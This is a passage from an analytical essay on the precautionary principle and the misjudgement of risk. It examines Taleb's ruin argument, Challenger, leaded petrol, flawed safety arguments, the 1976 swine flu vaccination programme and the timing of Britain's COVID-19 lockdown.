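The first two grounds are reasons to apply the ordinary threshold properly, and only the third is a reason for a different rule. Sunstein's earlier article mentions a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which amounts to one expected death. A government that ignored this danger because it was improbable could correct its mistake simply by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths.

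Limiting the principle to catastrophes removes most of the conflicts, because few precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe, but the conflicts remain for those that could. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an article on decisions with unknown odds, warns of serious problems if eliminating the worst case would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own.

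### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that risks of ruin deserve special treatment even when their odds are known. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses his entire fortune or a species dies out. If humanity runs a 1% chance of ruin every year, its chance of surviving two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Its chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 years is below 1%.

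Repeatedly taking a smaller risk of ruin still leads to ruin, but it takes longer. If the yearly chance is one in ten thousand, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 37%. Taleb and colleagues think people overlook this because they judge each risk as if they were taking it only once, even though a risk that seemed reasonable the first time will seem reasonable again for the same reasons.

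The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk never shrinks. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance of ruin would be about 2%, however long humanity waited. A 1% risk that people take only once leaves a 99% chance of survival. The argument is a good reason to add up a whole series of risks before accepting the first, and to value anything that reduces them over time. It does not support the further claim by Taleb and colleagues that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

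Their second argument does not depend on repetition. Because ruin lasts forever, they treat its harm as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. An infinite loss would reduce the threshold in the formula to zero.

If ruin counts as an infinite loss, a one in a billion chance of it and a 50% chance both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller risk. Taleb and colleagues avoid some absurd results by treating certain risks as practically zero. They argue that nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end life on earth, because nature has survived trillions of small variations. That is sensible, but it is a judgement about probability, so their approach still needs a threshold below which a risk can be ignored, and they do not say where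 it lies.

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)," a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, applies the principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system. It argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for small amounts of nuclear power because an accident does local damage. It also places vaccines outside the principle. It applies the principle to genetically modified crops, arguing that they can spread uncontrollably and interbreed with wild plants, and that farmers grow the same varieties over huge areas.

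Taleb and colleagues would not be reassured by years of use without a disaster. They have a point, since a crop with a 1% yearly chance of causing ruin would still have a 74% chance of a clean record after thirty years. But a harmless crop would also have a clean record. The case against the crops depends on the biological claim that they could ruin the food supply or the ecosystem at all, which cannot be established by the arithmetic of repeated risks.

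### When refusing is also dangerous

A technology that carries some risk of ruin may also protect against ruin. Suppose a natural danger has a 0.2% chance of destroying humanity each year, and a new defence would end that danger but carries a one-time 1% chance of destroying humanity. Humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving a hundred years without the defence and a 99% chance with it. The defence is the safer choice over any period longer than about five years.

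The result depends on how much protection the technology gives and on the alternatives. If the technology removed only a tenth of the natural danger, it would take about fifty years to make up for its own risk. If a harmless defence were certain to be ready in three years, waiting would carry a 0.6% chance of ruin instead of 1%, so humanity should wait.

Taleb and colleagues also reject the argument for adopting modified crops to prevent famine, which they compare to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They blame hunger mainly on bad economic and agricultural policies. They suggest using less American corn for fuel, and mention vitamin fortification as an alternative to "golden rice", a crop modified to supply a precursor of vitamin A. This is a good reply where a safer remedy exists and governments will use it. Where they will not, continued hunger is one of the harms of refusing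 modified crops.

A famine, however terrible, is also not usually ruin in their sense. The reply is much weaker when the existing danger is as final as the danger from the technology. Taleb and colleagues do warn that acting against a ruinous threat can create new threats, and they prefer removing whatever causes the danger to adding something new. That advice is useful for dangers people create, but not for an asteroid, which people can't stop by giving something up. In that case, both acting and not acting carry a chance of ruin, and the only sensible course is to compare the probabilities.

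### Trial without error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case against "trial without error", his phrase for the rule that nobody may try anything new without first showing that it will do no harm. People learn what is dangerous largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule that allows no mistakes prevents much of the learning that would make later attempts safer. It also keeps old dangers in place when the new thing would have replaced something worse.

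Wildavsky's argument goes further than Sunstein's. A regulator could compare the known risks of a new drug with the known risks of going without it and still leave out what doctors would learn from using it. Wildavsky also doubted that anyone could foresee most dangers. He wanted societies to rely more on resilience, the ability to recover from harm, which depends on spare wealth and knowledge.

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors, and Taleb and colleagues accept the method on that condition. They write that progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes stay limited, and that a local failure gives people useful information while a global one does not. They could therefore agree with Wildavsky that small experiments are valuable and still disagree with him about whether a particular technology can fail everywhere at once.

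People must also notice the errors in time to correct them. Asbestos did not threaten humanity with ruin, but by the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. Lung diseases from asbestos usually appear decades after exposure, so factories could use it for years without apparent trouble.

The size of a trial also matters. Suppose a new product will seriously harm one user in 500. A trial with 100 people has only an 18% chance of harming anyone, so it will probably make the product look safe. A trial with 1,000 people has an 86% chance of harming at least one. Even then, doctors may mistake the harm for a common illness, and a one-year trial will miss any harm that takes twenty years to appear. If the product can spread beyond the people who agreed to use it, as a modified microbe might, even the trial with 100 people could be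 too large.

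## Why institutions underrate some dangers and overrate others

A careful trial can miss harm that takes decades to appear, but institutions also misjudge dangers when good evidence is available. One reason is that experts, like the students who took Moore and Healy's quizzes, are too sure of their estimates. Whether an institution underrates or overrates a danger depends partly on who bears the consequences of each kind of mistake and who notices it.

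### Experts' margins of error

Physicists have measured constants such as the speed of light many times and published a margin of error each time, so the earlier margins can be checked against later measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined this record in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* and found that physicists consistently underestimated their errors. In a 2002 reprint, they describe Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which turned out fifteen years later to be off by three standard deviations. If his margin had been sound, the chance of an error that large would have been about 1 in 370. Millikan had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and repeating the experiment with the same value would not have exposed the mistake.

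In *Not Normal* (2016), Bailey ran a similar check on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference within each pair by the pair's combined standard uncertainty, the usual margin of error.

| | Pairs differing by more than 1 standard uncertainty | Pairs differing by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 32% | 0.00006% |
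| Medical research | 47% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 12% |

Small disagreements between measurements were somewhat more common than the stated margins of error implied, but very large ones were more than 30,000 times as common. The margins were therefore least reliable for extreme errors, which are what precautions guard against. Some of these errors came from influences nobody had considered. For five years, physicists at a collider near Geneva did not realise that electric trains were affecting their measurements. Six experienced national laboratories had far fewer extreme disagreements than other laboratories when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, but did little better at chemical analysis.

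Forecasters can be overconfident about the size of an outbreak. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports an informal survey in which experts gave a range for each of four outcomes at the end of 2020, and were 75% sure that each range would contain the actual figure. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' ranges. Laypeople did worse, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. Four outcomes are a small sample, and because they all come from one pandemic, a single surprise could push all of them outside the ranges. Deaths and infections were higher than most of the experts expected, whereas the 2014 Ebola outbreak was milder than experts had predicted.

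The New York Fed (2024) compared professional economic forecasters' stated uncertainty with their actual errors. The two matched fairly well for forecasts of up to a year, but forecasters were overconfident about longer ones. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), which says the data covered 1982 to 2022, attributes the overconfidence to underestimating how much conditions can change. Slow feedback may also contribute, because forecasters learn less often how their long-range predictions turned out.

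### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission, whose members included the physicist Richard Feynman, to investigate.

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' odds, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. About 1 in 25 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature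 designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that the earlier rockets carried no people, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman found this unclear, because it could mean either that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Officials also treated past successes as proof of safety. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before the accident without losing one. A run that long had a 79% chance under the engineers' estimate and was almost certain under the managers'. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, although the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

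They could learn much more from the condition of the O-rings. After several flights, engineers had found that hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring did not fail until the cut was one radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a crack running a third of the way through a bridge beam under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design allowed for no crack, so the crack shows that the designers misunderstood something.

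The night before the Challenger launch was unusually cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The debate about temperature had focused on the flights with damaged O-rings, which included both warm and cold launches. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that damage had occurred on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the launch with the risks of advanced AI, points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. They still had enough evidence to justify a delay, which would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew.

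Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. Inspectors had found the earliest cracks in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. It then redefined failure as a complete fracture rather than a crack, and by that definition no engine had failed.

He suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. They were overconfident only if they believed it, but the launch was undercautious either way. NASA did better with the shuttle's software. A separate group tested it as an adversary of the programmers, treated every error it found as serious, and found only about six unexpected ones. Managers had recently suggested cutting those tests as unnecessary so late in the programme.

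NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. That loss rate was much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers', even though NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger.

### Leaded petrol

The Challenger engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe, and opponents of leaded petrol faced a similar burden for decades. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and a scientist at the US Public Health Service had warned in 1922 about lead dust along busy roads. In October 1924, the concentrated additive killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and poisoned dozens more.

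The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned there that poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Robert Kehoe, the industry's medical adviser, said the companies would give up the additive if somebody proved it was an actual danger. A government committee then examined 252 drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might reveal harm and recommended that the government keep studying the question.

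The government left most of that work to the industry. Kehoe did it at the University of Cincinnati, in a laboratory financed by General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl, the company that sold the additive. His research dominated the subject for about four decades. He regarded the lead in people who lived far from traffic as natural, and thought adults could safely have up to about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels with natural ones. Patterson estimated that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as they would have without industry.

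Evidence that lead harmed children accumulated in the 1970s. Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Between 1976 and 1980, as American refiners added less lead to petrol, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

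Estimates of the damage from lead vary widely, but even the lower ones are very large. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated in 2022 that lead from petrol had cost Americans alive in 2015 about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 each on average. They had to infer many people's childhood exposure from petrol use and assume how much each increase in blood lead lowers IQ. The United Nations Environment Programme credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. For lead from all sources, including paint and batteries, the Global Burden of Disease study estimated about 900,000 deaths in 2019. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimated 5.5 million for the same year, with a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million, because they also counted effects on the heart that don't come through high blood pressure.

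The committee had none of these figures in 1925, so they can't show by themselves that it was undercautious. But the evidence it did have was worrying. Lead was a known poison that accumulates in the body, the committee had studied a few hundred adults for a few months, and engineers knew that alcohol also reduced knocking, though at a higher price. Allowing sales might have been defensible if independent scientists had looked for harm in the meantime, but the government left that search to the sellers and gave up most of what it could have learned. Kehoe may have believed everything he published, but the companies that paid him had little reason to finance a study likely to end their sales.

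### When the safety argument may be wrong

An estimate of danger depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving the probability of a catastrophe really gives the probability on the assumption that the report's reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

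Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. This possibility contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million, to the overall risk. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes another 0.999 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 5 in a million, anyone relying on the report's estimate would skip a precaution that the corrected estimate justifies.

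The same correction would have helped at NASA. A manager who gave the engineers just a 10% chance of being right should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, a hundred times the official figure. The correction also matters for the very low odds that engineers calculate for reactor accidents.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals do. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them.

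One example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far greater than its estimate of the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. When an estimate is that low, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physicists have made a mistake.

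Nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails, and in the one-in-a-million example the total risk depends heavily on that number.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million |

A flaw in a proof that something is safe doesn't make that thing dangerous. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the Brookhaven argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument didn't account for the fact that people could only observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Anyone who wants to use the formula to stop a project therefore needs a reason to think the danger would be substantial if the safety argument were flawed.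 Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea how large that danger would be for the Large Hadron Collider, and take this as a reason for more analysis.

More analysis helps most when it relies on different assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls to almost exactly one in a million. The later safety report on black holes had this structure. It argued that black holes made in a collider would evaporate, that any that lasted would be unlikely to behave in the one way that could make a collider more dangerous than cosmic rays, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out a fast-growing kind. Two studies that share a theory or a funder give less protection than multiplying their chances of error suggests.

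Ord and colleagues reject some people's worry that the formula would forbid everything because no one can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they argue, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel. The correction also barely changes estimates of ordinary risks. A claimed 10% risk, for example, might become 10.001%.

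### Pressures towards overcaution

The Challenger launch and leaded petrol had powerful supporters, and the people at risk had little say, so institutions were under pressure to underrate the danger. They are under pressure to overrate a danger when it is frightening and the harm from avoiding it is hard to see. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein observe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that people respond to the hazards they perceive, so mistaken perceptions are likely to misdirect their efforts at protection. Psychologists call an unlikely event that kills many people at once a dread risk, and people tend to fear such events more than dangers that kill as many people a few at a time.

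Many people stopped flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reasoned that dread led some of them to drive instead, although driving is more dangerous. He compared fatal crashes in the United States in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in the previous five years. In 2004 he estimated that about 350 more people had died on the roads than expected, more than were killed aboard the four hijacked planes. He later estimated that there were about 1,500 extra deaths over twelve months.

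Gerd Gigerenzer attributed extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks to people driving instead of flying, but his critics dispute the cause. In 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues reported that Americans as a whole had not driven significantly more than existing trends would predict. Road deaths did increase in the north-east, near the attacks, where more drivers in fatal crashes also received citations for alcohol or drugs. The researchers suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Both explanations link extra deaths to the reaction to the attacks, but only Gigerenzer's links them to avoiding planes. The number of extra deaths also depends on the estimate of how many people would have died on the roads anyway.

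Travellers in September 2001 could not know whether more hijackings would follow, so avoiding planes was not obviously overcautious. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan later calculated that disasters on the scale of 11 September would have had to happen about once a month for flying to be as risky as driving. A traveller might have feared that for a week or two, but it became harder to believe as the months passed.

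People also judge harm more severely when it comes from something they do. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) told participants about a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent those deaths but might kill some children. Anyone who only wanted to minimise deaths would accept the vaccine if it killed up to 9 in 10,000. Many participants set a lower limit, about 5 on average. Ritov and Baron called this omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action. In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that the way researchers asked about acceptable risk had exaggerated the bias, and their own experiments found little sign of it. Baron and Ritov defended the result the following year, so how common the bias is remains disputed.

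Omission bias, where it exists, can cause both overcaution and undercaution. It makes people too cautious about a vaccine's side effects and not cautious enough about the disease. It can also protect an established danger such as leaded petrol, because withdrawing a product that has been on sale for years is an action and leaving it on sale is an omission. Institutions have a further reason to prefer omission, because the public can usually identify the victims of something an official allowed but seldom the victims of something an official delayed. Drug regulators are the standard example.

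### Confident predictions of disaster

Warnings can be overconfident too, but a single outcome rarely shows that they were. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an October 2005 survey that asked experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The virus did not, but that hardly counts against an expert who gave it a 10% chance. A single outcome is a better test of a forecast made with near certainty.

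In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines killed millions of people that decade, but nowhere near hundreds of millions. His prediction cannot be defended, as failed warnings sometimes are, by saying that it prompted the action that prevented the disaster, because he had said that no emergency programme could prevent it.

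His certainty also affected what he recommended. He endorsed a plan to stop sending food to countries he considered beyond saving, including India, whose wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. Food aid makes sense if a country has a fair chance of recovering, so only someone who is almost sure that it won't recover would consider the aid wasteful.

The flawed-argument formula lowers such estimates, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 5%. The overall chance of disaster is then about 80%. That still justifies any precaution worth taking at a 1% chance of disaster, such as storing grain, but not one worth taking only if the chance is at least 95%.

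## Pandemic decisions: swine flu in 1976 and COVID-19

In 1976 the United States tried to vaccinate its whole population against an influenza pandemic that never came. In March 2020 the United Kingdom imposed a COVID-19 lockdown that a public inquiry has since judged a week too late. The American programme was a false alarm in its outcome, and the British delay was a missed hazard. Whether either government made a bad decision depends on what its officials knew and what else they could have done.

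### From Fort Dix to a national programme

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began catching respiratory infections. One private left his sickbed to join a march and died in early February. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that he and several others had caught a type of flu normally found in pigs. Scientists believed that a relative of this virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. Blood tests later suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 recruits, so it could clearly pass between people. But nobody found it spreading outside the base.

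Flu specialists had theories that made the outbreak look ominous. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne argued that pandemics came every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another was due by the end of the decade. Other researchers thought that old strains returned after about sixty years, once most of the people immune to them had died. Both theories were based on very few cases. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review of the programme requested by the next health secretary, lists the pandemic years as 1918, 1957 and 1968, which gives gaps of 39 and 11 years.

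The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and needed an early decision to have enough by autumn. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, raised the possibility of making and storing the vaccine, and asked what evidence would justify going further. The committee barely discussed the idea.

Another member, Reuel Stallones, later explained the committee's reasoning with a four-cell table like the one for the cracked bridge. According to *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, he thought public health suffered avoidable harm in only one cell, a pandemic without a vaccination programme. He counted a programme without a pandemic as no loss. If a false alarm does no harm, the threshold probability is zero, and any chance of a pandemic justifies vaccinating everyone.

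David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that combined producing the vaccine and vaccinating people in a single proposal, with two weeks to decide. He described a strong possibility of a pandemic but gave no probability. His superiors accepted the proposal, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March. Congress provided $135 million.

Over the summer, officials had trouble finding the right dose for children, and insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Congress passed a law to deal with the insurance problem only after an illness that was briefly suspected to be swine flu, and later named Legionnaires' disease, killed people at a convention in Philadelphia. Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and several states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no sign that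 the vaccine had killed them. When millions of old people receive an injection, some will die by coincidence in the following days, but the CDC had not prepared the states for this.

More than 40 million people received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. By December, doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never restarted mass vaccination, and no swine flu pandemic followed. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues later counted 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome between October and January. Nearly half of them, 532, had received the vaccine beforehand, compared with only about a fifth of all Americans. The researchers estimated that the vaccine caused slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400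 cases in all. *Reflections* puts the deaths at about one per two million people vaccinated, or some 20 people.

### Whether the programme was worth its cost

The 1968 pandemic had cost the American economy an estimated $3.9 billion, and the 1957 pandemic $7 billion. If the vaccination programme would have prevented the whole loss, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic like the one in 1968 was above about 3.5%, or the chance of one like that in 1957 was above about 1.9%. If the programme would have prevented only half the loss, these thresholds double to about 7% and 4%.

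The $135 million excludes some of what the states spent and the harm from side effects, and the economic losses exclude the value of the lives lost. The 1968 pandemic killed at least 34,000 Americans. Vaccinating 200 million people at the risk later estimated for Guillain-Barré would have killed about 100. Counting only deaths, and again assuming a perfect vaccine, mass vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic like 1968's was above about 0.3%. The threshold would be much lower for a pandemic like 1918's.

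Nearly everyone Sencer consulted, apart from Kilbourne, thought a pandemic less likely than not. That could mean a probability of 30%, which would easily justify the programme, or 1%, which on the economic figures would not. Some of the scientists put numbers on the danger, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give the president a number. Without one, Ford could not compare the danger with any threshold or tell whether it had grown or shrunk since March.

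The chance of a pandemic had almost certainly shrunk by October. Suppose it was 10% in March, and that a coming pandemic would have had an 80% chance of being detected somewhere in the world by October. Nobody found another outbreak, so the chance would have fallen to 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. This is between the two economic thresholds and well above the threshold based on deaths alone.

By October, though, the government had already bought most of the vaccine and could have stored it. Injecting people at once would have prevented only the additional harm that a stored vaccine would have come too late to prevent. If vaccinating after a second outbreak would have saved three-quarters of the lives, vaccinating beforehand could have saved only the remaining quarter, and the threshold based on deaths rises from 0.3% to about 1.2%. These rough figures do not prove that the injections were overcautious,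 but they make it hard to call making the vaccine overcautious, since that was the only part of the plan that could not wait.

### Deciding more than had to be decided

Neustadt and Fineberg list seven features of the decision, beginning with specialists' overconfidence in theories based on meagre evidence. The specialists drew conclusions consistent with what they knew, but argued for them more forcefully than evidence from a few past pandemics could justify. Neustadt and Fineberg also blame personal agendas. Flu experts had long wanted the government to treat flu as seriously as polio or measles, and Cooper wanted to promote preventive medicine.

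Health officials were also eager to make their elected superiors do the right thing. Sencer promoted his plan when he could have set out the options and let the politicians choose. His memorandum set a short deadline and gave no probability of a pandemic, which left the president very little to decide.

The mistake that most shaped the programme was committing too early to more than was necessary. *Reflections* argues that Sencer should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it. He could have asked for immediate production and tied vaccination to a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. State health officials who doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that, if vaccine had been available, they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of swine flu's return.

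That estimate may be optimistic, because people were more willing to make promises about an emergency that had not happened. Supporters of immediate vaccination feared that flu would spread too quickly for a stockpile to be much use. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that a trigger has a terrible drawback, since some people would have to die before anyone could know that a killer strain had returned. They still think it was a mistake to inject tens of millions of people on the evidence available in 1976.

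The officials had also failed to prepare for changing their minds. They reviewed the programme in June and July, but they had never written down the assumptions it depended on. Among other things, it required that one dose be enough for each person, that the states finish in three months and that manufacturers need no new law to protect them. If the officials had listed these assumptions in March, they could have checked them in June. Neustadt and Fineberg also argue that nobody questioned the scientific reasoning or the practical plans hard enough, and that officials neglected the press and the long-term credibility of their institutions. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, and had now lost its innocence. If people ignored its next warning as a result, the false alarm would have done harm that the figures above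 don't include.

### Britain's late lockdown

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". The report, which covers political decisions, finds that all four governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020. It partly blames misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. That belief was overconfident and led the governments to act with too little caution.

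On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from one another and households with symptoms to stay at home. It imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds that by 13 March it was already clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated and that hospitals were at risk of being overwhelmed. The finding of undercaution therefore does not depend only on hindsight. The Inquiry thinks lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary. It rejects the criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, because by then they had left themselves little choice.

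The Inquiry's best-known figure is that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It comes from an Imperial College London model. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, reconstructed the epidemic in each English region from deaths, hospital admissions, tests and blood samples, then changed the timing of the lockdown in the model. Their model put actual deaths in the first wave at 48,600. The ranges in the first two rows below don't include any uncertainty in that figure.

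| Change to the first lockdown | Estimated effect on deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Start one week earlier | 23,000 fewer by 1 July | 10,200 to 32,700 fewer |
| Start one week later | 84,200 more by 1 July | 43,300 to 132,100 more |
| End two weeks earlier | 9,400 more by 2 December | 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more |
| End two weeks later | 8,300 fewer by 2 December | 1,100 to 14,100 fewer |

In the model, one extra week of lockdown at the start saved more lives than two extra weeks at the end, because infections were growing exponentially in March. But Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have left more people without immunity and led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

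The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000 deaths. In February 2026 the statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* finds that this wording overstated the certainty of a model's result and that the Inquiry misdescribed what the figure measured. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many lives would have been saved by bringing forward all of these measures, not just the lockdown.

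In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite, but said the finding on timing was based on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard and did not depend on one model.

### Whether infections were already falling

The statistician Simon Wood has argued that the UK lockdown did not cause infections to start falling. People who died of COVID-19 had usually caught it more than three weeks earlier, and several studies had measured how much this delay varied. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2020) used these measurements and the number of deaths each day to estimate how many people had caught a fatal infection on each day. He found that these infections were already falling before the first full day of lockdown on 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they started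 to fall only a day or two later.

An earlier Imperial College analysis had found that infections rose until the eve of lockdown. Wood attributes the difference to an assumption about the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. In the earlier model, R could change only on days when the government announced a measure, and the model favoured a few large changes over several small ones. When Wood let R change smoothly in the same model, the model also showed infections falling before lockdown.

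Knock and colleagues used more kinds of data and still found that only national lockdowns brought R consistently below 1. Wood and a co-author rebuilt that model, removed some of its strong assumptions about the first lockdown, and again found that infections started falling earlier. The timing of the peak in infections is still disputed, partly because the two sides' estimates differ by only a few days and nobody measured new infections directly.

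Even if Wood is right about the peak, lockdown may have saved many lives. He says his analysis does not suggest that lockdown had no effect on transmission, and he estimates that R fell further afterwards. Infections can also rise among the people most likely to die while total infections fall. Knock and colleagues estimated that infection risk for care home residents kept rising during lockdown and peaked between 31 March and 20 April, depending on the region.

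Ministers could not have known Wood's result on 23 March. Deaths lag infections by weeks, so the evidence they had then pointed to a growing epidemic. His finding is better evidence about which measures worked than about whether the decision was reasonable.

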